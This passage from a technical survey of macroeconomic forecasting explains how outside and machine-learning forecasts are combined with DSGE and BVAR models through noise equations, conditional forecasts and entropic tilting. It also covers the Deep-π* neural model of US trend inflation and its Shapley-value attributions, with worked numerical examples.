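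In Chib and colleagues' method, no information passes from the transformer back to the DSGE model. If the transformer predicts a higher interest rate, forecasters can't use the DSGE model to attribute the rise to any of its shocks. A DSGE-VAR allows partial feedback, since Del Negro and Schorfheide use the VAR estimates to update the theory's parameters, which is how the Spanish growth estimate rose.

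For future work, Chib and colleagues propose using the trained transformer to re-estimate the DSGE model. It would replace the slow calculation of how probable the data are under each set of DSGE parameters. The current transformer can't do this because it receives only past data, not the parameters that generated them. It has learned an average over all 10,000 simulated economies, mixed with the real one.

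## Feeding outside forecasts back into a structural model

Chib and colleagues do not feed the transformers' forecasts back into their DSGE model. Drautzburg's method offers a way to do this by adding an outside forecast to a DSGE model's data as a noisy observation. Drautzburg tested it with human forecasts, the median answers to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes every quarter. The method needs only a forecast and the typical size of its error, so a machine-learning forecast can be used instead.

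### One extra observation equation

For each outside forecast, Drautzburg adds an equation to the model:

zₜ₊ₕ = yₜ₊ₕ + uₜ₊ₕ

where zₜ₊ₕ is the forecast made in quarter t for h quarters later, yₜ₊ₕ is the actual figure for that quarter, and uₜ₊ₕ is the forecaster's error. The equation treats the forecast as a blurred early copy of the data. Where the survey offers no forecast, the observation is missing and the Kalman filter skips it, as it does any other gap.

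In the local-level example, the model forecasts inflation of 3.0 percent next quarter with a variance of 2, half from uncertainty about the trend and half from noise. Suppose an outside forecaster predicts 5.0 percent, with an error variance of 2.

1. The outside forecast is 2.0 above the model's. This gap has variance 2 + 2 = 4, because either forecast could be wrong.
2. The gain for next quarter's inflation is 2 / 4 = 0.5, so the forecast rises to 3.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 4.0. Its variance falls to (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1.
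3. The trend accounts for only half of the model's forecast variance, so its gain is 1 / 4 = 0.25. The estimated trend rises from 3.0 to 3.5.
4. For every later quarter the model now forecasts 3.5, since it expects the noise to average zero.

Adding a predicted residual of 1.0 would also give 4.0 for next quarter, but it would leave the trend and all later forecasts at 3.0. The Kalman filter instead assigns half of the revision to the trend and half to a one-off disturbance. In a DSGE model, it divides the revision among the named shocks. Once the official figure arrives, the outside forecast no longer affects the estimates, because it is only a noisy measurement of that figure and adds no further information.

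Real survey forecasts have to be converted into the model's variables. The DSGE models predict output per person, so Drautzburg adds an equation for population growth. A forecast of growth between two calendar years enters as a weighted average of seven quarterly growth rates, with weights rising from 1/16 to 4/16 and falling back to 1/16. Drautzburg estimates the model's parameters without the survey and holds them fixed, since a few extra observations would barely change them.

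The same forecasters also tend to be wrong in the same direction at several horizons. Drautzburg estimates that, on average, 41% of the error in the current-quarter inflation forecast carries over to the next quarter's forecast, and 57% to the forecast for four quarters ahead. Without these links, the filter would treat the same people's forecasts at different horizons as independent evidence.

### How far the model bends

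Drautzburg estimates the standard deviations of the survey's errors from its track record and multiplies them all by a common factor, κ (kappa). At κ = 1, the filter weights the survey according to its past accuracy. As κ approaches zero, the model treats the survey's numbers as if they were data, and as κ grows, their influence fades to nothing. In the inflation example, κ has the following effect.

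| κ | Noise variance | Weight on outside forecast | Revised forecast | Reported variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 4.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 3.40 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.04 | 3.08 | 1.92 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The Smets-Wouters model responds in a similar way. When Drautzburg raised the survey's forecasts of output growth for the current and next quarter, the model's forecast moved by less than half as much at κ = 2 and by a tenth as much at κ = 5.

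κ controls both the weight on the outside forecast and the confidence in the result, so a forecaster can't set them separately. At κ = 0.01, the model's forecast variance for next quarter's inflation is near zero, although the outside forecaster's errors have a variance of 2. This doesn't affect the published results, because Drautzburg evaluates only point forecasts, but a central bank that also wanted a range of likely outcomes could not use the model's variance.

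### News and noise

Drautzburg's equation is an example of the noise approach. In the news approach, which Francesca Monti introduced in 2010, the outside forecast measures what the households and firms inside the model expect. The forecast helps only if these expectations contain information about the economy that the model's data do not.

In many DSGE models they reveal nothing. In Drautzburg's notation, the states follow xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B εₜ and the data follow yₜ = C xₜ₋₁ + D εₜ. If the model has as many shocks as observed series and D has an inverse, one can solve the data equation for the shocks and substitute them into the state equation:

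xₜ = (A − B D⁻¹ C) xₜ₋₁ + B D⁻¹ yₜ

If the matrix in brackets is stable, the influence of the unknown starting state fades and a forecaster can infer the current state from the data alone. For example, with one state, one series, A = 0.9, C = 0.5 and B = D = 1, the bracket equals 0.4, so an initial error of 1 in the estimated state shrinks to 0.4 after one quarter and to less than 0.001 after two years. The current state determines the model's own forecast, so once it is known, a survey of expectations adds no information.

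The Smets-Wouters model has seven shocks and seven series, so it meets this condition. The news approach can still help with a nowcast, because the survey appears before the official figures for the quarter. The noise approach works at longer horizons too, because the outside forecast then carries information about future shocks, which past data cannot reveal.

Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012), in *DSGE Model Based Forecasting*, define the two approaches by what the forecast error is independent of:

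Noise: z = y + u, with u independent of the outcome y

News: y = z + v, with v independent of the forecast z

A faulty thermometer fits the noise assumption because its error is unrelated to the true temperature. Good forecasts fit the news assumption. They vary less than outcomes do, because nobody can foresee every extreme outcome, and their errors are largest when the outcome is extreme.

In the inflation example, the noise approach gives a forecast of 4.0 with variance 1. The news approach gives 5.0 with variance 2, because Del Negro and Schorfheide assume that the outside forecaster has already used any useful information in the model's data. The two approaches give the same result only when the error variance is zero.

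Drautzburg's choice mixes the news and noise assumptions. The derivation starts from an efficient outside forecast, meaning one whose errors were unpredictable when it was made. Such a forecast satisfies Del Negro and Schorfheide's news assumption, but the filter treats its error as noise. If the survey's participants have all the information in the model and more, it is best to adopt their forecast unchanged, which the noise equation can do only if κ is close to zero.

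Del Negro and Schorfheide applied the noise approach to nowcasts from Blue Chip, a commercial survey of forecasters, using a version of the Smets-Wouters model and forecast dates from 1992 onwards. The root mean squared error for current-quarter output growth fell from 0.58 to 0.43 percentage points, but forecasts for later quarters did not improve. For the interest rate, the error fell from 0.12 to 0.01 in the current quarter and from 0.35 to 0.31 three quarters later. The gains for output growth were probably brief because, as in the local-level example, a revision lasts only to the extent that the filter assigns it to a persistent state, and much of the quarterly movement in output growth is short-lived.

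Treating surveys as the expectations of agents in the model was less successful. It required adding shocks, because the model would otherwise have had more observed series than shocks. Adding long-run expectations of output growth raised the current-quarter error for output growth from 0.58 to 0.74, partly because survey participants were too optimistic. Adding interest-rate expectations reduced the next-quarter error for the interest rate from 0.23 to 0.14 but made the forecasts of output growth and inflation worse.

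### The test from 1997 to 2018

Drautzburg tested the noise approach with two DSGE models at 87 quarterly dates, from the second quarter of 1997 to the end of 2018. One is the Smets-Wouters model. The other, which Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Schorfheide published in 2015, adds financial frictions, so firms pay more to borrow when their finances weaken.

Using the survey reduced the mean absolute error for output growth by more than 50% at some horizons and for inflation by up to 30%. In the model with financial frictions, the error for current-quarter output growth fell from just above 0.8 percentage points without the survey to just below 0.4 with it, when κ was 1 or less. At longer horizons, the errors are for average growth from the forecast date onwards, so better forecasts for the first few quarters also lower the error for the three-year average.

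The table shows which κ gave the lowest error. The brackets give the range of values that were not significantly worse at the 90% level.

| Forecast | Current quarter | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, Smets-Wouters | 0.25 (0.01 to 0.5) | 0.01 (0.01 to 0.25) | 0.01 (0.01 only) | 0.01 (0.01 only) | 0.01 (0.01 only) |
| Output growth, financial frictions | 0.01 (0.01 to 1) | 0.5 (0.01 to 1) | 0.5 (0.01 to 1) | 0.01 (0.01 only) | 0.01 (0.01 only) |
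| Inflation, Smets-Wouters | 0.25 (0.01 to 1) | 0.01 (0.01 to 0.5) | 0.01 (0.01 to 1) | 2 (0.01 to 2) | 0.01 (0.01 to 5) |
| Inflation, financial frictions | 0.01 (0.01 to 2) | 0.01 (0.01 to 2) | 5 (0.01 to infinite) | 5 (1 to 5) | 2 (1 to 5) |

For output growth, the best κ is usually 0.01, the smallest value Drautzburg reports. With this value, the combined forecast practically equals the survey wherever the survey has a forecast. The DSGE model can be used to interpret the survey's forecasts and extend them to other series and later quarters, but it adds little to their accuracy. The test therefore shows that the survey predicted output growth better than either DSGE model, but Drautzburg doesn't report the survey's own errors, so the results don't show whether the combined forecast beats the survey alone.

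Inflation in the model with financial frictions is the exception. There the best κ is 5 at four and eight quarters, so the model barely moves towards the survey, and at four quarters ignoring the survey altogether is not significantly worse. Drautzburg takes this as support for the view that financial frictions help to explain inflation after the 2008 crisis. But this model's regular data also include long-run inflation expectations from surveys. The survey forecasts may therefore add less new information, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of the frictions.

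Drautzburg also selected the best κ on the same quarters used to evaluate it. A forecaster in 1997 would not have known whether to choose 0.01 or 5. There is also little independent evidence at the longest horizons, because 87 quarters contain only seven non-overlapping twelve-quarter periods.

### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters had ways to impose outside information on a model long before Drautzburg's paper. Daniel Waggoner and Tao Zha published the standard method for conditional forecasts in 1999. It computes what a VAR predicts for every other series if some series follow a given path. Let m be the list of all the model's forecasts, Σ their covariance matrix, R a matrix that picks out the restricted values, and r the values imposed on them. The revised forecasts are

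m + G(r − Rm), where G = ΣR′(RΣR′)⁻¹

Suppose the model forecasts inflation of 3.0 with variance 2 and an interest rate of 2.5, and the errors of the two forecasts have a covariance of 1. Imposing inflation of 5.0 raises the interest-rate forecast by (1 / 2) × 2.0, to 3.5. Inflation becomes 5.0 with zero variance. This suits a question such as "what if inflation were 5%?" but overstates the certainty of an outside forecast.

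Chan, Pettenuzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional forecasts in large Bayesian VARs with multiple equality and inequality constraints*, use a general version in which the restricted values have mean r and covariance Ω. The central forecasts stay the same, and their covariance becomes

Σ − G(RΣR′ − Ω)G′

With Ω = 0, this is the exact method of Waggoner and Zha. With Ω = 2, the inflation forecast is 5.0 with variance 2, as under Del Negro and Schorfheide's news assumption. Ω is the variance that remains after the revision, whereas the variance of u in Drautzburg's equation is the variance of the noise in the observation. A forecaster who confuses the two would get an inflation forecast of 5.0 instead of 4.0.

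Chan and colleagues also let the forecaster specify a range. If the forecaster requires only that inflation be between 4.5 and 5.5, the model's forecast becomes 4.92. This is in the lower half of the range because the original forecast was below the range.

They tested both kinds of condition on a BVAR with 31 quarterly US series, from 1995 to the third quarter of 2022. In one version, real GDP over the next four quarters had to follow the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, with Ω set to match the typical disagreement among its participants. In the other, GDP had to stay within the middle half of the individual forecasts. The table gives RMSFE ratios relative to the same BVAR without conditions.

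| Series | Median, 1 quarter | Median, 4 quarters | Range, 1 quarter | Range, 4 quarters | Median, 4 quarters, to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption growth | 0.82 | 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Consumer-price inflation | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Employment growth | 0.90 | 1.18 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Industrial production | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Interest rate | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

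Chan and colleagues imposed only the survey's GDP forecasts, but this improved the one-quarter-ahead forecasts of all five series because the BVAR's estimated correlations carry the information to the other series. Part of this gain probably arises because professional forecasters can use monthly data not yet included in a quarterly model.

The same correlations can also make forecasts worse, as they did in the pandemic. Conditioning on the median made the four-quarter forecasts of employment 29% better up to 2019 but 18% worse over the full period. Ranges were much more reliable and gave the lowest error of any condition for all six series that Chan and colleagues report, at all four horizons.

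The published point errors vary with Ω, which is hard to reconcile with the method because, according to the formula, Ω changes the revised variances but not the central forecasts. For consumption one quarter ahead, the error ratio is 0.90 when Ω is small, 0.82 in the middle case and 0.75 when Ω is large. The exact ratios for the median therefore deserve some caution, as does the advantage of ranges over the median.

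### Entropic tilting

John Robertson, Ellis Tallman and Charles Whiteman brought entropic tilting into macroeconomic forecasting in 2005. It works on simulated forecasts, so the model doesn't have to be linear or its errors normal. The forecaster draws n possible outcomes y₁, …, yₙ from the model, which initially all have the same weight, then looks for new weights w₁, …, wₙ that minimise

Σ wⱼ log(n wⱼ)

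subject to Σ wⱼ = 1 and Σ wⱼ yⱼ = z. The first expression is the relative entropy, which measures how far the new weights depart from equal ones. The conditions make the weights add up to one and the weighted average equal the outside forecast z. The solution makes each weight proportional to exp(γyⱼ), where the forecaster chooses γ so that the average comes out right.

If the draws are normally distributed with mean 3.0 and variance 2, setting γ = 1 raises their average to 5.0. A draw of 6.0 then gets 2.7 times the weight of a draw of 5.0. The tilted forecast has a mean of 5.0 and the model's original variance of 2. With normal errors, tilting gives the same result as a conditional forecast with a suitable Ω.

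The computation becomes less precise when the two forecasts are far apart, because few draws lie near the target and these receive most of the weight. In the example, 5,000 tilted draws contain about as much information as 680 equally weighted ones.

Forecasters can also tilt a model's predicted distribution to match more than the mean of an outside forecast. Krueger, Clark and Ravazzolo (2014), in *Using Entropic Tilting to Combine BVAR Forecasts with External Nowcasts*, imposed both the mean and the variance of a nowcast on a BVAR, which made the predicted distributions slightly more accurate than imposing the mean alone. The outside forecast then sets the centre of the distribution and its track record sets the width, whereas κ controls both.

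Clark and Mertens (2025), in *Entropic Tilting of Forecasts to SPF Histograms*, impose whole sets of survey probabilities on a model's forecasts. In their illustration, 60% of the model's draws put inflation above 2%, but the survey probability is 50%. Tilting multiplies the weight of every draw above 2% by 5/6 and that of every other draw by 5/4. Within each group, the model's distribution keeps its shape. With several histograms, for different series or years, the computer adjusts the weights to fit each in turn until they fit all of them.

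Clark and Mertens applied tilting to a BVAR with changing volatility and evaluated quarterly forecasts from 1996 to 2025. Tilting improved accuracy on average, but the gains came from the years around the 2008–9 recession and the start of the pandemic, and the survey didn't help in normal periods. Most of the useful information came from the survey's unemployment forecasts for one to three years ahead.

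*Bayesian VAR Forecasts, Survey Information and Structural Change in the Euro Area* (Ganics and Odendahl, 2019) likewise found that tilting a BVAR's forecasts to the European Central Bank's survey significantly improved both point and density forecasts. But both studies used surveys of people, who are less likely to repeat the model's errors than a machine-learning forecaster trained on the model's output.

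### Counting the same evidence twice

In the inflation example, the revised forecast of 4.0 has a variance of 1 only if the errors in the two forecasts are uncorrelated. Training the machine-learning model on the structural model's output makes them correlated. If the structural model places the trend too low, its estimated states, residuals and simulated data all contain that error, and the machine-learning model learns from them. The filter then treats the machine-learning forecast as independent evidence, even though it partly repeats the structural forecast.

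Suppose the two errors have a correlation of 0.8. Their covariance is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the average of the two forecasts has variance

0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 2 × 0.25 × 1.6 = 1.8

Combining the forecasts reduces the variance only from 2 to 1.8, but the model calculates it as 1. Its 95% interval, from about 2.0 to 6.0, would contain the outcome about 86% of the time.

Repeating the loop makes this worse. If the forecaster enters the same outside forecast again, the model's forecast moves from 4.0 to 4.33 and its reported variance falls to 0.67. A third pass gives 4.5 and 0.5. The forecast drifts towards 5.0 and the reported variance towards zero, although no new information is added after the first pass. In practice, the forecaster would retrain the machine-learning model on the revised states between passes, so its forecast would change a little each time, but its errors would still be correlated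 with the structural model's.

Drautzburg's simulations with a small three-equation model show that too much confidence in outside forecasts can reduce accuracy. The outside forecasts were true future values plus noise about as large as the model's own one-quarter error. When the filter used the correct noise variance, they reduced the root mean squared error one quarter ahead by 28% for output and 26% for inflation. When it assumed a standard deviation 40 times too small, they raised the error by 4% and 16%. Four quarters ahead, they still helped under this assumption, but less than with the correct variance. When the outside forecasts were much more accurate, understating their noise had very little effect on accuracy. Their simulated errors were unrelated to the model's, so the results reflect excessive trust in general, not shared errors.

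One remedy is to estimate the covariance from past forecast errors and include it in the update. If M is the variance of the structural model's error, S that of the outside forecaster's and c their covariance, the best weight on the outside forecast is

w = (M − c) / (M + S − 2c)

and the combined forecast has variance (MS − c²) / (M + S − 2c). With M = S = 2 and c = 1.6, the weight stays at 0.5 and the forecast at 4.0, but the reported variance is now the correct 1.8.

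The best weight on the outside forecast is hard to estimate when one forecast is more accurate than the other. Suppose the outside variance is 1.5 and 40 quarters of past errors show a correlation of 0.8. Even if the errors are independent over time, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.65 to 0.89. The best weight is 0.70 at the lower end and 1.10 at the upper end, where the forecaster should move past the outside forecast, away from the structural model's. A cautious forecaster would limit the weight to between 0 and 1.

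Combining no longer helps when the machine-learning model has the structural forecast among its inputs and uses it as well as possible, because it has then already used all the information in that forecast. The covariance equals the outside forecaster's own variance, here 1.5, and the formula gives the outside forecast a weight of exactly 1. This is Del Negro and Schorfheide's news assumption, and it may describe a good hybrid better than the noise equation does.

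Two forecasts that nearly always agree probably share most of their errors, so the gap between them gives an early warning before outcomes are known. If each forecast's errors have a variance of 2, the gap would have a standard deviation of 2.0 if the errors were uncorrelated, but only 0.9 if their correlation were 0.8.

A forecaster with too short a record to estimate the covariance can inflate the noise variance instead. Getting a reported variance of 1.8 requires setting κ to 3, which raises the noise variance from 2 to 18. But the weight on the outside forecast then falls to 0.1 and the revised forecast to 3.2, so most of the outside information is lost. The true variance is now 1.93, still a little above the reported one. In this example, raising both variances from 2 to 3.6 works better, because it leaves the forecast at 4.0 and gives the correct variance of 1.8. The right factor still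 depends on the correlation, so the forecaster needs at least a rough guess of the correlation.

### A machine-learning forecast in place of the survey

There seems to be no published test of Drautzburg's method with a machine-learning forecast. In the closest precedent, Krueger and colleagues tilted their BVAR to nowcasts from statistical models as well as from the survey. They nowcast GDP growth and inflation with a regression on monthly indicators, and unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate with small monthly VARs. Between 1988 and 2013, the survey's nowcasts improved the BVAR more for GDP growth and inflation, while the statistical models' nowcasts were more accurate for unemployment and the bill rate. Computer-generated forecasts can therefore replace the survey's for some series. But these nowcasting models are conventional econometrics rather than machine learning, and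 the BVAR is not structural.

*MOSES*, a study of Russian GDP and inflation, combines many machine-learning forecasts with those of BVARs through Bayesian predictive synthesis, which uses finished forecasts as inputs to another statistical model. This method does not revise the states of any structural model. *Predictive economics* (2025) mentions that some central banks are trying out machine-learning nowcasts to support or adjust their DSGE models.

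Replacing the survey could also reduce accuracy. In a 2025 International Monetary Fund working paper, Akepanidtaworn compared nowcasting methods in simulations and in six countries and found that traditional econometric models tended to beat machine learning. Complex nonlinear methods overfitted the short GDP series. Linear methods did best among the machine-learning approaches, and they beat the econometric models where GDP series were long and high-frequency indicators were plentiful.

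Chib and colleagues' transformers, described earlier, give probabilities for ten bins, the form that Clark and Mertens's method requires. If 20% of the DSGE model's draws put inflation in the top bin and the transformer gives that bin a 40% probability, each of those draws would get twice its original weight. But 90% of each training batch comes from simulations of the same DSGE model, so the reweighting would count much of that model's information twice.

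TimesFM and Moirai were trained on different data from a DSGE model, so they should share fewer of its errors. However, their training data may include part of the test period. This leakage would make their past errors too small, so the estimated noise variance would be too low and the structural model would move too far toward their forecasts.

*MACROCAST* avoids most of that problem because its developers fine-tune it separately on each data vintage. Its forecasts from 1999 to 2024 provide about 100 quarters of errors from which to estimate the noise variance and the correlation with a DSGE model. Drautzburg's code already accepts any DSGE model written for Dynare, a widely used program for solving such models, so researchers could replace the survey's columns with *MACROCAST*'s forecasts with little new programming.

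## A neural network inside a model of trend inflation

Drautzburg adds an outside forecast to a structural model that is already estimated. Montes-Galdón instead puts neural networks inside the structural model and estimates the two together. The model, Deep-π\*, estimates US trend inflation, the part of inflation that persists after temporary price changes fade. Every movement in the trend comes from observed indicators, so an economist can ask which of them raised it. The answers depend on how the network is built, and on a link between the labour market and inflation that the network learned in 2021 and that weakened in 2022.

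### From random shocks to observed indicators

The standard model of trend inflation, which James Stock and Mark Watson published in 2007, is a local-level model with variances that change over time. One equation describes inflation as a trend plus noise, and the other describes the trend as its previous value plus a random change. When the noise in monthly inflation becomes more volatile, the estimated trend responds less to each new figure. Deep-π\* changes both equations.

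| | Stock and Watson | Deep-π\* |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | πₜ = π\*ₜ + εₜ | πₜ = φ₁πₜ₋₁ + … + φ₁₂πₜ₋₁₂ + (1 − φ₁ − … − φ₁₂)π\*ₜ + εₜ |
| Trend | π\*ₜ = π\*ₜ₋₁ + ηₜ | π\*ₜ = θπ\*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − θ)τₜ |
| Source of trend movements | ηₜ, a random shock | τₜ, a function of 122 monthly indicators |

In both models, πₜ is consumer-price inflation in month t, π\*ₜ is the trend and εₜ is the surprise. A deviation from the trend lasts one month in the Stock-Watson model, whereas the twelve coefficients φ in Deep-π\* let inflation return to its trend gradually.

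Montes-Galdón sets θ at 0.995, so the trend moves 0.5% of the way towards τ each month. To lift the trend from 2.0% to 2.25% in one month, τ would have to be 52%. It is easier to think of τ as a push on the trend than as the level of the trend that the month's conditions imply, which is how Montes-Galdón describes it. The trend would come close to that level only if the same conditions lasted for decades. A cap on τ limits the trend's movement to about 0.8 percentage points a month.

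Montes-Galdón fixes θ in advance, so the data have less influence on how fast the trend can move than in the Stock-Watson model, where the estimated variances determine it. With a much lower θ, a flexible network could make the trend follow inflation from month to month.

Montes-Galdón tries two designs for the network that produces τ. The encoder reads only the current month's indicators and passes them through layers of 61, 30, 15, 7 and 3 units to a single number. The attention design first replaces each indicator with a weighted average of its current and past values. Months in which the indicators formed a pattern similar to the current month's get more weight. Among equally similar months, the weight halves with every two or three months further back, so the average mostly covers the recent past.

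Each design has about 10,000 weights, or about 15 for each of the 671 months in the sample. To limit overfitting, Montes-Galdón shrinks the weights towards zero, switches off random units during training, and averages five networks trained from different random starts. Thirteen consumer-price series enter with a one-month lag, because the network could otherwise calculate the month's inflation from its components. In the main versions, a second, smaller network estimates how large the surprises in inflation typically are at each date.

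### Two definitions of the trend

Montes-Galdón estimates the model with two loss functions, which define the trend differently:

current trend: minimise the average of −log p(πₜ), given past inflation and the indicators up to month t

forward-looking trend: minimise the average of −log p(πₜ₊ₕ) for h = 1, …, 12, given the data up to month t

Here p is the probability density the model assigned to the actual inflation figure. The current trend is the persistent part of today's inflation. The forward-looking trend is the level that best predicts inflation over the following year, and it matters more to a central bank setting interest rates.

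Estimated on the full sample, the forward-looking trend peaked in March 2021, the current trend eight to twelve months later, and inflation in June 2022. But the loss function fits each month's trend to the next twelve months of inflation, so the network's weights reflect inflation after March 2021, much as a smoothed state reflects later data. When Montes-Galdón re-estimated the model every month from December 2020 to November 2023, using only data up to that month, the lead at the peak disappeared.

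| | Current, encoder | Current, attention | Forward-looking, encoder | Forward-looking, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, full sample | 6.7% (March 2022) | 7.1% (November 2021) | 7.2% (March 2021) | 7.5% (March 2021) |
| Peak, monthly re-estimation | 9.4% (June 2022) | 10.0% (June 2022) | 10.7% (June 2022) | 10.7% (June 2022) |
| Average revision, percentage points | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

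A revision is the gap between the trend as estimated at the time and the full-sample estimate for the same month. The average revision is 1.2 points for the Stock-Watson model, about the same as for the current trend. This is a little surprising, because the trend in Deep-π\* has no random shock, so later observations could not change its past values if the network's weights stayed fixed. But each new month of data changes the weights, so the trend is still hard to locate at the end of the sample, a difficulty Orphanides and van Norden found in output gaps.

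The estimated trend depends on how trend inflation is defined. A 2026 brief from the Richmond Fed compares several models, and in one of them the trend rose less during the pandemic surge, which suggests that the surge was transitory.

### The neural Phillips curve

An earlier design also put an economic equation inside a network. A Phillips curve relates inflation to expected inflation and the output gap, and neither is directly observable. Goulet Coulombe (2022), in *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap*, divides a network into separate parts, called hemispheres, and adds up their outputs:

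πₜ₊₁ = long-run expectations + short-run expectations + real activity + commodity prices + error

Each hemisphere takes different inputs. The long-run term depends only on the date. The short-run term uses surveys of expected inflation and past prices, the activity term uses the labour market, industrial production and the national accounts, and the commodity term uses oil, gas and metal prices. Most of these inputs come from a dataset of 248 quarterly US series that starts in 1960. The network has more than two million weights, far more than Deep-π\*.

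Because the model only adds the hemispheres' outputs together, an economist can interpret the activity term as the output gap's contribution to inflation. But this also means that activity and expectations can't strengthen or weaken each other's effects. The data also identify only the product of the gap and its coefficient. A gap of 2 with a coefficient of 0.5 contributes one point to inflation, and so does a gap of 1 with a coefficient of 1. Goulet Coulombe separates the gap from its coefficient in a variant where the coefficient depends only on the date and the gap only on the activity data.

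The network predicted the 2021 rise in inflation out of sample. In its estimates, the rise came first from a jump in expectations and then from a strongly positive output gap from late 2020. At their peaks both effects were about as large as in the 1970s, but they faded much faster. SUERF (2023), a European forum for research on money and finance, contrasts these results with those of the usual statistical models, which had encouraged confidence that the rise would not last. However, the first draft of Goulet Coulombe's paper dates from October 2021, when inflation had already risen sharply, so hindsight may have helped with the model's design, though not its estimation.

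Several later models build on the same idea. Goulet Coulombe and two co-authors developed the network's treatment of volatility in a 2026 paper. Montes-Galdón also cites a 2025 Bank of England paper that replaces the network with boosted trees. The paper separates demand from supply by restricting which way each indicator can move inflation, and finds that a very tight labour market amplified the recent surge. Allon-Pineda (2025), in *Inflation Unpacked*, applied the hemisphere network to Philippine inflation for the country's central bank. Deep-π\* applies the idea to the trend itself and lets all the indicators interact.

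### Joint estimation against two stages

Goulet Coulombe objects to the usual practice of estimating an output gap from activity data and then putting it into an inflation regression, because the first step ignores inflation. Suppose a dataset has nine series on production and one on job vacancies, and only vacancies help to predict inflation. A common factor estimated from all ten series will mostly follow production, but a network trained to predict inflation can give most of its weight to vacancies.

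Joint estimation also avoids two problems from the earlier cases. In Deep-π\*, the trend in each month depends on indicators up to that month, in both training and forecasting, so the network never trains on smoothed states and then forecasts from filtered ones. The model also produces only one forecast, so there is no risk of treating two forecasts that share errors as independent evidence.

The main drawback is that Deep-π\* has to learn all of its weights from 671 monthly inflation figures. A two-stage approach would first fit a factor model to the 122 indicators, using about 82,000 observations, and only the second stage would rely on inflation alone.

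The estimated trend is also less independent of the forecasting task. Pellegrino's business cycle estimate is the same whichever share index the trees predict, and an economist can compare it with recession dates before using it. In Deep-π\*, changing the loss function moves the trend by more than 0.7 percentage points on average, even with the same data and equations. If the trend looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the network, the fixed value of θ or the autoregressive part is responsible.

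Deep-π\* is also harder to correct with an outside forecast. The Kalman filter can revise a state only if that state is uncertain in the model, and in Deep-π\* the indicators and the network's weights determine the trend exactly. If a forecaster added a survey forecast using Drautzburg's method, the filter would revise only the expected surprises in inflation, not the trend. To change the trend, the forecaster would have to allow for uncertainty in the network's weights or restore the trend's random shock.

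### How Shapley values divide a movement

In a linear model, an indicator's contribution is its value multiplied by its coefficient, but in a neural network its effect can depend on the values of the other indicators. An indicator's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that indicator is added, averaged over every order in which the indicators could be added.

Suppose a model predicts inflation from employment and money growth. Leaving an input out means setting it to its usual value.

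| Inputs at their observed values | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 |
| Employment only | 4.0 |
| Money only | 3.0 |
| Both | 4.4 |

If employment comes first, it adds 2.0. If it comes after money, it adds 4.4 − 3.0 = 1.4. Its Shapley value is the average, 1.7. Money adds 1.0 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.7. The two values sum to the full rise of 2.4.

Separately, the two inputs would have added a total of 3.0, so their interaction is −0.6. The Shapley rule gives each input half of this interaction. The equal split is a convention, since the data do not show which input was responsible for the overlap. Montes-Galdón found a negative interaction between employment and money in all four estimates with changing volatility.

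For Deep-π\*, Montes-Galdón sorts the 122 indicators into nine groups and computes τ for all 512 combinations of groups in every month. Leaving a group out means setting its indicators to their sample medians. This gives exact values, which would be impossible for the individual indicators because they have about 5 × 10³⁶ combinations. Each group's contributions to τ then accumulate in the trend with the same weights as τ. A contribution that lasts one month therefore adds little to the trend, while a smaller one in the same direction for two years can add a lot.

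Some of these combinations never occurred. For April 2020, for example, the calculation needs the network's output for collapsed production with normal employment, and the network had no similar month to learn from. Montes-Galdón tested a less serious concern, whether the results depend on using medians, by replacing them with averages for 2010 to 2019. No group's contribution to the rise after January 2019 changed by more than 0.52 percentage points.

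### What raised the trend after the pandemic

The table gives each group's contribution, in percentage points, to the trend's rise from January 2019 to its peak. It uses the full-sample estimates with changing volatility.

| Group | Current, encoder | Current, attention | Forward-looking, encoder | Forward-looking, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.08 | 2.76 | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| Real activity | 1.45 | 0.83 | 1.95 | 0.66 |
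| Money and credit | 0.49 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 2.78 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 0.24 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| Prices | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| Housing | 0.23 | −0.69 | −0.37 | −0.41 |
| Other | 0.49 | −0.30 | −0.17 | 0.53 |
| Total | 5.12 | 5.34 | 4.91 | 5.56 |

The labour market accounts for 41% of the current trend's rise in the encoder and 52% in the attention design. Its share is also within this range in versions with constant volatility. The designs differ more on which labour-market indicators mattered. Unemployment and claims for unemployment benefits subtract 0.26 points from the rise in the encoder but add 1.39 in the attention design. The results for payrolls and vacancies are more similar, with both adding to the rise in each design.

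The two designs give different main causes for the rise in the forward-looking trend. The encoder attributes 75% of the rise to real activity and employment and 13% to money and credit, while the attention design attributes half of it to money and credit. Yet the two trends differ by only 0.18 percentage points on average, and neither design forecast inflation significantly better than the other in these versions.

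The disagreement comes mainly from how the designs use past data. Money and credit surged in the spring of 2020. The encoder reflects the surge only in the months when it happened, while the attention design keeps it in the weighted average for several more months. When Montes-Galdón kept the estimated attention weights but included only the current month of money and credit in the average, the contribution fell from 2.78 to 1.31 points. Averaging has the opposite effect on real activity, because the April 2020 collapse and the later rebound partly cancel out.

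Economists have long argued that money affects inflation with a delay, which may favour the attention design. The result is still weak evidence that the delay exists, because the choice of design determined whether the network could represent one. Even within the encoder, the contribution of money and credit to the forward-looking trend falls from 1.76 points with constant volatility to 0.66 with changing volatility.

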